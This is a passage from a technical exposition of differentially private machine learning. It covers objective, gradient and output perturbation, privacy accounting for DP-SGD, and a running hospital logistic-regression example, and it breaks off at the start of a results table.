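At σ = 20 the first part is at most 0.00125. The other part has no upper limit because the noise is Gaussian, and δ covers its rare large values. If g were a fixed vector, b·g/σ² would be Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most L/σ, or 0.05 for the hospital.

An ε of 0.5 is ten such standard deviations, far more than δ = 0.00001 requires, because the formula of Kifer and colleagues reserves half of ε for the determinants. The condition Λ ≥ 2β/ε limits their contribution to ε/2, and the required σ is (2L/ε)·√(2 ln(2/δ) + ε), which is close to the classical Gaussian formula with ε/2 in place of ε. The hospital's determinants use only 0.0025 of the 0.25 set aside for them, so almost half of its privacy budget goes unused.

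### The dependence on dimension

The vector g is the extra record's gradient at the published weights, which depend on b, so g is not fixed. Kifer and colleagues treated g and b as independent in their proof. Redberg and colleagues point out this error, which Agarwal and colleagues found independently in 2023.

For generalised linear models, the result still holds with a small correction to δ. The gradient g of the logistic loss is the feature vector x multiplied by a number that depends on the noise b in a complicated way. Since x does not depend on the noise, b·x follows a normal distribution. The number is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so |b·g| is at most |b·x|. Because this bound uses absolute values, the proof has to assume that the number always takes the worse sign, which roughly doubles δ.

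For other convex losses, g can turn towards or away from b as b changes. The only general limit is then L‖b‖, and the typical length of b is σ√d. The determinants also add more to the privacy loss, because one record can add curvature in all d directions, which makes Redberg and colleagues' bound on their contribution d times as large. At fixed noise, the guarantee therefore weakens as the number of weights grows. With 20 weights √d is about 4.5, and with a million it is 1,000.

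The algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues is valid for linear classifiers, the only models it covers. Its density step holds for any direction of g because the gamma noise is already longer in higher dimensions, but its determinant step relies on the linear form, which ensures that two differing records change H in at most two directions.

The requirement is easy to overlook. Logistic regression with more than two classes is convex, but its loss depends on one weighted sum per class, so it is not a generalised linear model in the sense used here and the two-class theorem does not apply to it directly.

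### Tighter accounting

Redberg and colleagues also replaced the loose accounting. They first subtract the cost of the determinants from ε, which leaves

ε̃ = ε + ln(1 − β/Λ)

The logarithm is negative, so ε̃ is a little smaller than ε. They then apply the exact test of Balle and Wang to what remains and double the result:

δ = 2 · [Φ(L/2σ − ε̃σ/L) − e^ε̃ · Φ(−L/2σ − ε̃σ/L)]

This holds when ε̃ is at least L²/(2σ²), and a second formula covers smaller ε̃. The theorem applies only to generalised linear models with a ridge weight above β.

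For the hospital, the tighter analysis allows σ ≈ 7.4 instead of 20 without any change to the algorithm. The noise then moves each weight by about 0.07 if the ridge term supplies all the curvature, or 0.03 if the data's curvature is included. The bound on the average rise in the training objective falls from 40 to 5.5.

A better analysis could reduce the noise only slightly further. Redberg and colleagues consider the linear loss x·w, for which the perturbed objective has its minimum at −(x + b)/Λ. Publishing that point amounts to applying the Gaussian mechanism to x, so no analysis that covers every permitted loss can allow less noise than that mechanism needs. For sensitivity 1 and the hospital's ε and δ, the mechanism needs noise of at least 7.03, about 5% below 7.4.

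A weaker ridge penalty distorts the model less, but it leaves a smaller ε̃ in the formula, so σ has to rise. Redberg and colleagues choose the smallest ridge weight that keeps σ within 1.3 times the noise of the plain Gaussian mechanism. By that rule, the hospital could lower its ridge weight from 100 to about 2.5 and use σ ≈ 9.1. Neither number depends on the patients' records, so choosing them this way uses no privacy budget, whereas trying several ridge weights on the data and keeping the best one would use some.

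They prove a companion result in terms of Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that bounds an exponential average of the privacy loss. It has a parameter α above 1, and the costs of several releases at the same α simply add up. The cost of objective perturbation is

−ln(1 − β/Λ) + L²/(2σ²) + (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[e^((α−1)|X|)]

where X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation L/σ. The same expression without the first term, and with X in place of |X|, is the cost of the ordinary Gaussian mechanism. This version gives slightly looser values of ε for a single release. Its use is in combining objective perturbation with other private steps, especially private tuning, for which the tightest known bounds are in Rényi form.

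### Stopping short of the exact minimum

All these theorems cover the exact minimiser, but software stops near it. The perturbed objective then has a small nonzero gradient r at the published weights, so the noise is b = r − ∇J(w) and the weights alone no longer determine it. The change-of-variables proof does not account for r's dependence on the data and the solver's path.

Iyengar and colleagues proposed a fix in 2019 called approximate minima perturbation. The trainer runs any solver on the perturbed objective until the length of the gradient falls below a tolerance τ, then adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights and publishes the result. Because the perturbed objective is strongly convex, a point whose gradient is shorter than τ lies within τ/Λ of the true minimum.

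The original proof contained the same error about the dependence between noise and weights. In the corrected proof, Redberg and colleagues split the release into the exact minimiser, which objective perturbation protects, and the solver's error. Given that minimiser, the solver's error has length at most τ/Λ on any dataset, so one record can change it by at most 2τ/Λ, and Gaussian noise hides a change of that size. The privacy losses from the two parts add up.

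With τ = 0.01, the hospital's weights would be within 0.0001 of the minimum, and the error would have a sensitivity of 0.0002. Noise of 0.01 on each weight would then add only about 2% to the Rényi privacy loss of the main step. Redberg and colleagues fixed this noise at 0.15 in their experiments, which would move the hospital's weights twice as far as b does. A solver can reach a much smaller tolerance on a convex problem with 20 weights, and the added noise can shrink in proportion.

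The trainer has to check the gradient rather than run a fixed number of steps, because the number of steps needed to get within a given distance of the minimum depends on the starting distance. The trainer does not know the starting distance, which depends on the data.

This guarantee does not depend on the solver. The trainer can therefore try several learning rates on the same perturbed objective without using more of the privacy budget, whereas with noise on the gradients every trial run uses some of it. Objective perturbation also takes little computation. Redberg and colleagues show that about n·log n gradient evaluations are enough to reach the best possible order of training error for smooth generalised linear models, compared with about n² in the standard analysis of DP-SGD, which adds noise at every training step.

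They also removed the need for a loss with a bounded slope by clipping each record's gradient to a maximum length C. For a convex generalised linear model, the clipped gradient is still the gradient of a convex function. That function follows the original loss until the slope reaches the limit, then continues as a straight line, and it has the same smoothness constant β. Clipping makes squared loss usable even though its slope is unbounded, but the model then minimises a different loss.

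### Publishing a finite number of gradient steps

Watkins and Arora omit the extra noise at the end. They draw b once, start from w = 0, take N full-batch gradient steps on the perturbed objective, and publish the last iterate. Everything after the draw of b is deterministic, so the weights after N steps are a function of b, and the question is whether it can be inverted.

At the exact minimum, the zero-gradient condition gives b directly as a function of the weights. For a finite iterate, Watkins and Arora track the derivative of the weights with respect to b through training. Each gradient step multiplies this derivative by a matrix that depends on the curvature at the current weights. They compare the result with a simpler recursion that always uses the curvature at the final weights, which they can solve exactly. The difference between the two shrinks geometrically with the number of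 steps N. After enough steps, the map from noise to weights is invertible on a large ball that contains nearly all the draws of b, so the change-of-variables argument applies again. δ includes the probability that b falls outside the ball.

The proof still requires strong convexity and smoothness, and it also requires that the second derivative of the loss not change too fast, a condition logistic loss meets. The guarantee covers replacing one record, and it approaches the guarantee for the exact minimiser as N grows.

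The paper's worked example has a million records, 10,000 features and a ridge weight of 0.01 on the averaged objective. On the summed scale, the noise has σ = 10. The main theorem requires at least 1,319 steps and gives δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1. A more detailed calculation shows that δ is below 10⁻⁷ after 519 steps. With 99% probability over the sample, the model's expected regularised loss on new data is at most 0.059 above the best possible. The privacy noise accounts for about 0.0001 of that, and nearly all the rest comes from the finite sample. For the hospital, the main theorem requires roughly 1,100 steps.

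The solver's starting point must not depend on the noise b. Watkins and Arora construct a case in which the solver starts at a multiple of b and, for a particular step size, the two contributions of b cancel in the final weights. The published weights are then an exact function of the data, so they provide no privacy.

The practical gain over approximate minima perturbation is small for a model like the hospital's, where a precise solver makes the extra noise negligible. Each step is also a full pass over the data, so the method can need more computation. In one setting, with the ridge weight chosen to suit the sample size, on the order of n^1.5·log n gradient evaluations are enough. The result matters more as a proof that gradient descent can stop early without a second source of noise.

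### Random curvature instead of a random slope

The linear term b·w changes the slope of the objective by the same amount everywhere, so it can hide one record only if that record's slope is bounded everywhere. Clipping enforces such a bound by changing the loss. Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, instead randomise the curvature. They add

a·(w − w₀) + (s²/2)·(w − w₀)ᵀW(w − w₀)

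where a is a Gaussian vector, s sets the strength of the second term, W is a random matrix with positive curvature in every direction, and w₀ is a fixed point chosen without looking at the data. One suitable choice of W is a Wishart matrix, which is GGᵀ for a matrix G of independent standard Gaussian numbers with enough columns.

The condition on gradients applies only at w₀, where the gradients of any two possible records must differ by at most some constant. In least-squares regression, a record's gradient is (w·x − y)x, which can grow without limit as w grows, but at w₀ = 0 it is −yx, which is bounded if x and y are. The losses must still be convex and smooth, and each record may add curvature in only a limited number of directions.

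The Gaussian vector a hides the records' gradients at w₀, so the proof can treat every record's loss as if it had its minimum there. Smoothness then limits how fast a record's gradient can grow away from w₀, and the gradient needed to overcome the random curvature grows at the same rate. The proof again changes variables, from the published weights back to the random matrix W, and uses the fact that a small change to W changes its probability density only slightly. If the solver stops early, adding Gaussian noise to its output accounts for the error, as in approximate minima perturbation.

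Cortild and Cartis tested this on least-squares regression with a lasso penalty, restricting the weights to a bounded region. The training error of the linear version grew with the size of the region, because the bound on the gradients also grows with it. The training error of the quadratic version stayed stable.

Logistic regression gains little from this, since its gradients are bounded everywhere. Suppose the hospital used half of its ε to hide the gradients at zero and half for the random curvature. The vector a would need a σ of about 20, and the random matrix would have to add curvature of at least 16 in every direction, whereas the theorem of Kifer and colleagues requires a ridge weight of only 1. The hospital would get a stronger guarantee, one that covers replacing a record, but the tighter accounting for the linear version would still let it use much less noise.

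### Noise on the coefficients of a polynomial

The functional mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2012, also changes the objective before training. The trainer writes the loss as a polynomial in the weights, adds noise to each coefficient, and minimises the noisy polynomial. Cortild and Cartis describe this as perturbing a representation of the objective.

Logistic loss is not a polynomial, so the trainer uses the first terms of its Taylor series. Summed over the records, these are

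n ln 2 − ½(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·w + ⅛ wᵀ(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)w

The constant term does not affect the minimum. In the hospital example, the other terms have 20 linear and 210 quadratic coefficients. Each is a sum over patients, so the trainer can protect the coefficients with the ordinary Laplace mechanism.

The privacy proof is complete once the coefficients are noisy, because anything the trainer does with them afterwards is post-processing. The proof therefore doesn't require convexity, an exact minimum or determinants. The noisy polynomial can be made public, unlike the vector b in objective perturbation, and the trainer can minimise it with many different ridge weights without further privacy loss.

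The drawback is more noise, added to more numbers. One patient can change the 230 coefficients by at most √20/2 + 20/8, about 4.7, in total absolute value. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise on each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 13. The noise on the 20 linear coefficients alone would be comparable to the noise in objective perturbation. But the noise on the quadratic coefficients also changes the curvature of the objective, and can lower it by roughly 120 in some directions.

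The hospital's ridge weight of 100 and data curvature of 125 would together usually outweigh this. But real features are correlated, and some combinations of them hardly vary from patient to patient. In those directions the data add almost no curvature, so the noisy polynomial may bend downwards and have no minimum. The trainer then has to increase the ridge weight or discard the affected directions, both of which are post-processing. Gaussian noise would help if the hospital accepted its δ of 0.00001, since a standard deviation of about 5 on each coefficient would be enough.

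The problem grows with the number of features, d. The number of quadratic coefficients rises with d², and the total change one patient can cause rises in proportion to d. At 1,000 features, that total would be about 141 instead of 4.7, spread over half a million coefficients.

More records reduce the effect of the noise but do not make the quadratic approximation more accurate. The approximation is poor for confident predictions, so even without noise its minimum differs from that of the true logistic loss. Objective perturbation keeps the true loss, and for a fixed ridge weight its published weights approach the non-private ones as records are added, provided the curvature from the data keeps growing.

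## Gradient perturbation: clipping and noise at every training step

The privacy proof for objective perturbation assumes that training reaches an exact minimum, which a trainer can count on only when the objective is strongly convex. Gradient perturbation adds fresh noise at every training step, and its privacy proof holds wherever training ends. This is the main reason it became the dominant way to train neural networks privately. Williams and McSherry first studied gradient descent with noisy updates, and Abadi and colleagues published the version for neural networks, DP-SGD, in 2016.

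### One training step

DP-SGD repeats the following operations T times:

1. Sample a batch. Each record joins it independently with probability q, so the batch size varies around qn. This is Poisson sampling.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C by replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are.
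4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total.
5. Divide by the expected batch size qn, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

The noise multiplier σ is the size of the noise relative to C. For the hospital, C = 1 is the natural choice because no patient's gradient is longer than 1, so clipping changes nothing. The trainer divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on which records are in the data. The gradient of the ridge penalty, Λw, doesn't depend on any patient's record, so the trainer can add it without noise.

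### Why clipping is enough

Given the weights at the start of a step, one extra record adds at most one gradient to the sum. Clipping limits that gradient to length C, so the sum has sensitivity C for any loss function. Adding Gaussian noise to the sum is therefore an instance of the Gaussian mechanism, and computing the new weights from the noisy sum is post-processing. The next step can start from these weights because composition allows each release to depend on earlier ones.

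This argument doesn't rely on a minimum, a curvature or a bound on the slope of the loss, so the guarantee would hold even if training diverged or stopped after three steps. The clipping length C doesn't affect the privacy accounting either. As *Lap2* (2026) points out, C only rescales the noise after the trainer has settled the privacy loss, so doubling C doubles the noise and leaves ε unchanged. The trainer does have to choose C without looking at the data, or else count the privacy loss from looking.

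### Adding up the steps

Suppose the hospital takes 100 steps and uses all 10,000 patients in each, so q = 1. The noise it needs per step depends heavily on how it adds up the privacy loss across steps.

| Accounting for 100 full-batch steps | σ per step |
|---|---|
| Adding up the ε and δ of each step | 1,143 |
| Advanced composition | 588 |
| Rényi differential privacy | 97 |
| Exact test for Gaussian noise | 70 |

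Advanced composition is loose here because it holds for any kind of private step and so doesn't use the shape of Gaussian noise. An attacker who sees 100 totals, each with independent noise of size σ, can do no better than average them, which leaves noise of σ/√100 = σ/10. The hospital therefore needs 10 times the noise of a single release, which is 10 × 9.69 ≈ 97 with the classical formula and 70 with the exact test of Balle and Wang.

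Rényi accounting, a different calculation, also gives σ = 97. At order α, one full-batch step has a Rényi divergence of α/(2σ²), so 100 steps have a total of 50α/σ². A total of r gives ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and the trainer picks the α that minimizes ε. For 100 steps at σ = 97, the best α is about 48, which makes each of the two terms about 0.25. Abadi and colleagues used an early form of this method, the moments accountant.

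Converting the Rényi cost to ε loses some of the privacy. Numerical accountants avoid this by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss through all the steps, and for the hospital they would reproduce the 70. The running example keeps 97 so that it stays comparable with the 9.69 for a single release.

The noise of 97 per step is much larger than the 7.4 that objective perturbation needs, but it partly averages out over the steps. If the objective has a curvature of 225 in every direction, as in the estimate for objective perturbation, and the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the noise in each final weight is 97/(10 × 225), or about 0.04. A constant step size of 0.05/225 gives about 0.07, and objective perturbation at σ = 7.4 gives 0.03. Most of the difference between 0.04 and 0.03 comes from the privacy accounting, because σ = 70 with the shrinking step size would also give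 0.03.

### The gain from random batches

An attacker who does not know which records are in a batch learns less from it. At order α = 2, the Rényi cost of one step with Poisson sampling is

ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

When σ is well above 1, this is close to q²/σ², so a batch of a tenth of the data costs about a hundredth as much as a full batch. *PLRV-O* (2025) identifies this quadratic saving as the main strength of DP-SGD. Adding the cost over T steps and converting it to ε gives the scaling rule

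σ ∝ q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

For batches of about 1,000 patients, q = 0.1, and the hospital needs σ ≈ 9.7 for 100 steps. The total over such a batch is a tenth of the total over all patients, so scaling it up to estimate the full gradient also multiplies the noise by ten, to 97. Random batches so give the hospital the same privacy noise as full batches with a tenth of the computation. They don't make the model more accurate, and the choice of patients adds some randomness.

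The rule underestimates privacy loss when σ is small. At σ = 1, the true loss at Rényi order 2 is 1.7 times the rule's estimate, and at σ = 0.5 it is 13 times. At small σ, running many more steps with tiny batches therefore increases the privacy loss, although the rule implies that it wouldn't. For this reason, DP-SGD tends to work better with large batches than ordinary training does.

Numerical accountants usually give a smaller ε than Rényi accounting, and never a larger one when both use the same worst-case pair of output distributions. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that the two need different pairs when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. A numerical accountant needs one pair that is worst at every ε, which has to be built by splicing two pairs together. Rényi accounting needs a pair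 that is worst only at a single α, and Bok showed that a pair of two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures is enough. The Rényi ε is then smaller than the numerical one for some settings of batch size, noise and number of steps, and larger for others.

### Sampling in the proof, shuffling in the software

The usual privacy accounting assumes Poisson sampling, but most training software shuffles the records once per pass over the data and cuts the shuffled list into equal batches. Poisson sampling needs random access to the data, which is slow when the dataset is too large for memory, and it produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the compilers that run neural networks. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the records but assumed Poisson sampling in their analysis, and *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that state-of-the-art implementations still often do the same.

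The difference can be large. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson sampling with shuffling for a single pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and at least 10.99 under shuffling. Shuffling was barely better than taking the records in a fixed, known order. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling. Fixed batches have no room for an added or removed record, so to make the comparison fair, the paper defines neighbours by replacing a record with a blank one whose gradient is zero.

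With fixed-size batches, the other records can reveal which batch contains the record in question. An attacker who knows everyone else's data can spot a batch with one unusual or missing contribution and concentrate on it. Under Poisson sampling, each record joins each batch independently of the others, so the other records reveal nothing about which batches it joined.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed that substantial gaps between the privacy guarantees of shuffling and Poisson sampling remain over many passes, and built a way to run true Poisson sampling on large datasets with massively parallel computation. Other researchers have designed sampling schemes that are as easy to implement as shuffling but have privacy accounting close to that of Poisson sampling. One of these schemes assigns each record to k randomly chosen batches out of t.

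Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that one shuffled pass of M steps leaks a fixed, substantial amount unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). For M = 10,000 the threshold is 0.23, and any smaller σ implies that ε is at least about 0.98. A σ well above the threshold can still give poor privacy, as Chua and colleagues' figure of 10.99 at σ = 0.5 shows. The result also holds for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors, and for some of the newer sampling schemes.

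The hospital can avoid this problem by using full batches, which need no sampling. With 10,000 records and 20 features, a full pass over the data takes a fraction of a second.

### What clipping and noise cost

Clipping introduces a bias. Suppose three records have the gradients 1, 1 and −5 with respect to some weight. They add up to −3, so the weight should rise. Clipping to length 1 turns the −5 into −1, so the total becomes 1 and the weight falls. More data of the same kind would not help, because the clipped total points the wrong way on average. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result of Song and colleagues that, even for generalised linear models, the error relative to the original objective can remain constant in the worst case.

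A lower C therefore means less noise and more bias. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) analyses the two extremes. When every gradient in the batch is longer than C, clipping shortens them all to the same length and only their directions differ, so a record the model gets badly wrong counts no more than one it gets slightly wrong. When no gradient is longer than C, the step is ordinary gradient descent with noise. In real training, some gradients are clipped and others are not, and the proportion changes as the model improves and its gradients shrink.

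The noise also grows with the number of weights d, because each of the d entries gets its own noise. The noise vector has a length of about σC√d. The sum of the clipped gradients in a batch of b records has a length of at most bC, which it reaches only if all the gradients point the same way. With σ = 1, a million weights and a batch of 1,000, the noise is about as long as this maximum. For the hospital, the noise has length 434, and the sum over all patients can be as long as 10,000.

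Computing a separate gradient for each record also takes a lot of time and memory. Ordinary software adds up a batch's gradients as it computes them, without storing each one, but DP-SGD has to clip each gradient before adding it. For 1,000 records and a million weights, the separate gradients take up about 4 gigabytes. Ponomareva and colleagues call computing per-record gradients the slowest part of DP-SGD, and note that some implementations process the records one at a time.

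*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DP-SGD as very sensitive to the clipping length, noise, learning rate, batch size and activation function, so tuning uses a lot of the privacy budget. DP-SGD can also amplify existing biases, according to the survey. A plausible reason is that records from a small group tend to have unusual gradients, which clipping shortens and noise hides.

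### The best possible error for convex losses

For convex losses, theory settles how much accuracy a private method has to give up. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, measured the excess training loss, which is how far the private model's summed loss lies above the minimum. Their weights are confined to a convex region of diameter D, and neighbours replace one record. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest possible excess in the worst case is

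- L·D·√d / ε for convex losses with slope at most L
- L²·d / (n·m·ε²) if each record's loss is also strongly convex with constant m

The lower bounds hold for every (ε, δ)-private method, wherever it adds the noise. The bound for strongly convex losses matches the upper bound when m is not too small compared with L/D. Noisy gradient descent reaches both rates, even for losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss. Objective perturbation also reaches them, but only if the loss is smooth enough. The smoothed hinge loss that Chaudhuri and colleagues use for objective perturbation increases the error by a factor of up to √n.

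For convex losses, the excess summed loss doesn't grow with n, so the excess per record shrinks as 1/n. With strong convexity, the excess per record shrinks as 1/n². The hospital's weights lie in a region of diameter 23.6, so the convex rate gives a summed excess of about 211, or 0.02 per patient. Its ridge penalty corresponds to m = 0.01, so the strongly convex rate gives a summed excess of about 1, or 0.0001 per patient.

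These rates leave out constants and logarithms, and in the proven upper bound for the strongly convex case, the logarithms multiply to about 5,000 for the hospital. The direct estimate of 0.04 of noise per weight implies an excess of about 4, so the theorem shows how the error scales but can't be used to predict its size.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta's algorithm takes n² steps and uses one randomly chosen record in each. For the hospital this would be 100 million steps, each with noise about 175 times as large as the biggest possible gradient. The algorithm still works because the noise averages out over so many steps and choosing records at random keeps each step's privacy loss small. It requires a nonzero δ, since advanced composition has no counterpart at δ = 0. For δ = 0, the best rate for convex losses has d in place of √d. A different method achieves this rate by drawing the weights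 at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the training loss rises.

On new patients, the limited sample size usually adds more to the loss than privacy does. For convex problems, the best achievable excess loss has the form 1/√n + √d/(εn), as Bassily and colleagues established in 2019 and Watkins and Arora restate. For the hospital, the first term, from the limited sample, is 0.01, and the privacy term is 0.0009.

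### Releasing only the last weights

The standard accounting covers the weights after every step, although most trainers publish only the final ones. Hiding the intermediate weights might allow a smaller ε for the same noise, and Feldman and colleagues showed in 2018 that it does for smooth convex losses. Later work found conditions under which the privacy loss stops growing with the number of steps.

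When two training runs use the same noise but one includes an extra patient in the hospital's data, that patient's gradient pushes the runs apart at each step. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are not too large, the rest of the update never increases the distance between the runs, so noise from later steps helps hide differences that arose earlier.

A ridge penalty does more, because it pulls the runs together. With a step size of η = 0.05/225, each step shrinks the distance by a factor c = 1 − ηΛ ≈ 0.978. For a quadratic objective with curvature Λ, T steps then cost as much privacy as

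(1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T)

steps in the standard accounting. For 100 steps this is 72, and however long training goes on, it never exceeds 89. The hospital could lower its σ from 97 to 82. For 1,000 steps the saving would be much larger, with a σ of 91 instead of 306. According to Watkins and Arora, a 2024 paper by Bok and colleagues gives an exact privacy analysis of the last weights for strongly convex losses in general.

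Without strong convexity, the trainer has to keep the weights within a region of diameter D by moving them back whenever a step takes them out, so the distance between the runs never exceeds D. In 2022, Altschuler and Talwar proved that for smooth convex losses with bounded slope, the privacy loss stops growing after about Dn/(ηL) steps, where η is now the step size on the averaged gradient. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) extends this kind of bound to convex losses that are only weakly smooth.

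#### Non-convex losses

On a non-convex loss, an update can push the two runs further apart, by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ per step. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) describes its bound as the first that stops growing for a non-convex version of DP-SGD, again with the weights confined to a region. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) weakened the assumptions further, to a bounded region and a Hölder continuous gradient, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times some power, between 0 and 1, of the distance between the points. A smooth loss is the special case where the power is 1. The privacy loss levels off later than for convex losses, and at a higher value.

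Chien and Li's bound comes out of an optimisation over several quantities. Liang and colleagues give a closed formula for smooth losses. At Rényi order α, with batches of size b and noise of size s on the averaged gradient, the cost of the last weights is of order

(α/s²) · ((1 + ηβ)²D²/η² + C²/(nb))

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so training for longer doesn't increase the bound on privacy loss. But the term with D²/η² is large, because the noise of a few late steps has to hide a distance as wide as the whole region. The standard accounting gives a bound of about αC²T/(n²s²), which is smaller until T reaches roughly (nD/(ηC))². With 50,000 records, C = 1, η = 0.1 and a region of diameter 1, which ten clipped steps could cross, the formula gives the smaller bound only after about 250 billion steps. Chien and Li's bound is tighter, and in the settings they plot it is lower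 than both the standard accounting and the simple bound that follows from the diameter alone.

These theorems also depend on a Hölder constant, which is unknown for real networks. Chien and Li estimated it experimentally for a small two-layer network, but they stress that they don't claim networks satisfy the Hölder condition in general. A privacy proof requires an upper bound on the constant, and an estimate from sampled points doesn't provide one.

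Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss for which the final weights reveal exactly as much as all the intermediate weights together. An attacker who saw every step would compute the ratio of each step's likelihood with the target record to its likelihood without it, then add up the logarithms of these ratios. The gradient of Annamalai's loss does this calculation during training, storing the running total in the weights and updating it at every step. An attack on the final weights alone then matched the ε of the standard accounting.

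No ordinary network has such a loss. When ordinary networks are trained on sampled batches, attacks that see only the final weights have repeatedly recovered less than the standard accounting allows, as Annamalai also notes. Hiding the intermediate weights may still protect these networks, but current proofs don't give a useful ε for them, so anyone who needs a guarantee for a neural network has to use the standard accounting.

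### How accurate private neural networks are

Private training still greatly reduces the accuracy of neural networks. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), ten variants of the training method gave a convolutional network between 70.5% and 71.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best non-private networks exceed 99%, although they are much larger and learn from additional images. Attacks on the ten variants showed that ε was at least 1.37 in the worst case and found no evidence of leakage in three others. These are lower limits on ε, and the upper limit that the accounting guarantees can be much higher.

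The largest efforts train language models. Google trained VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, from scratch with DP-SGD and released it in 2025. Its guarantee of ε = 2 with δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so someone whose text fills many sequences has weaker protection. On standard benchmarks, VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a non-private model of similar size from 2019.

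Adding more noise to close the gap between sampling and shuffling would reduce accuracy. When Ertan and van Dijk trained networks at the noise levels their lower bound requires, accuracy fell substantially across models, datasets and batch sizes. Meaningful privacy may require even more noise, because the bound is only a minimum.

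## Output perturbation: noise on the trained weights

In output perturbation, the trainer fits the model with ordinary software, adds one random vector to the finished weights and publishes the sum. Unlike gradient perturbation, this method does not limit each record's influence at every step of training, so the privacy proof has to bound how much one record can change the finished weights. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, deriving that bound takes only a few lines.

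### How far one record can move the minimum

Let w be the exact minimiser of J on the hospital's data, and w′ the exact minimiser after one more patient joins. The gradient of J is zero at w. At w′, the gradient of J plus the new patient's gradient g is zero, so ∇J(w′) = −g.

Strong convexity forces the gradient to change by a minimum amount between any two points:

(∇J(w) − ∇J(w′)) · (w − w′) ≥ Λ‖w − w′‖²

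The left side equals g·(w − w′). Since g has length at most L, this is at most L‖w − w′‖. Dividing both sides by Λ‖w − w′‖ gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ L/Λ

Chaudhuri and colleagues use the averaged objective and replace a record instead of adding one. Each record's gradient then counts for 1/n, and the old and new gradients can point in opposite directions, so the gradient of the objective changes by at most 2L/n. Dividing by the strong convexity constant λ and setting L = 1 bounds the change in the trained weights by 2/(nλ). Because Λ = nλ, this is twice the bound for adding a record.

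The argument requires a convex loss with bounded slope, a strongly convex penalty and an exact minimum. Unlike the proof for objective perturbation, it requires no smoothness constant or generalised linear model, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. It therefore also covers losses whose curvature changes abruptly.

No general bound can be smaller, because if every record's loss is the linear function x·w, the minimum lies at −(Σx)/Λ, and a new feature vector of length 1 moves it by exactly 1/Λ. The hospital's data probably add a curvature of 125, which would limit the shift to at most about 1/225. But output perturbation, unlike objective perturbation, can't benefit from that curvature, because the guarantee must also hold for datasets that add none.

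### The noise on the hospital's model

In the hospital example, L = 1 and Λ = 100, so the sensitivity is 0.01. The classical Gaussian formula gives σ = 9.69 × 0.01 ≈ 0.097 on each weight, and the noise vector is about 0.43 long. The exact test of Balle and Wang lowers these to 0.070 and 0.31.

For a patient whose feature vector has length 1, noise of 0.097 per weight typically shifts the score w·x by 0.097, which changes the predicted probability of return by at most 2.4 percentage points. The training objective rises on average by at most σ²/2 times its total curvature over all 20 directions. The penalty adds 20 × 100 to this total and the patients add at most 10,000/4, so the average rise is at most about 21, or 0.002 per patient.

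Chaudhuri and colleagues give a version with δ = 0. It adds noise b of the same gamma type as in their objective perturbation, here with density proportional to e^(−nλε‖b‖/2), so shifting the minimum by 2/(nλ) changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε.

Half as much noise is enough for adding or removing a patient. The hospital's noise vector then has an average length of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.092 on each weight. That is slightly less noise than the classical Gaussian formula requires, and the privacy guarantee has no δ. With 12 or more features, however, Gaussian noise set by the exact test is smaller.

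### The two jobs of the ridge weight

Raising the ridge weight Λ lowers the limit on sensitivity and so reduces the noise, but it also pulls the weights towards zero, which biases the model. Suppose a weight vector of length 5 fits the hospital's patients well. The penalty can then raise the total training loss by at most (Λ/2) × 25 above that vector's loss. The table compares this bound with an upper bound on the average loss added by the noise, both per patient.

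| Ridge weight Λ | Noise σ on each weight | Cost of the noise | Cost of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.032 | 0.0004 | 0.38 |

At Λ = 1 the noise overwhelms the trained weights, and at Λ = 300 the penalty shrinks the weights too much. The sum is smallest near Λ = 30. The running example still uses Λ = 100 so that its numbers are comparable across methods.

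Chaudhuri and colleagues measured this trade-off for logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which holds census records of about 45,000 people with 105 features after preprocessing. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Always answering no gives an error of about 25%. At ε = 0.1 for replacing a record, with δ = 0, the errors were:

| λ on the averaged objective | Without noise | With output perturbation |
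|---|---|---|
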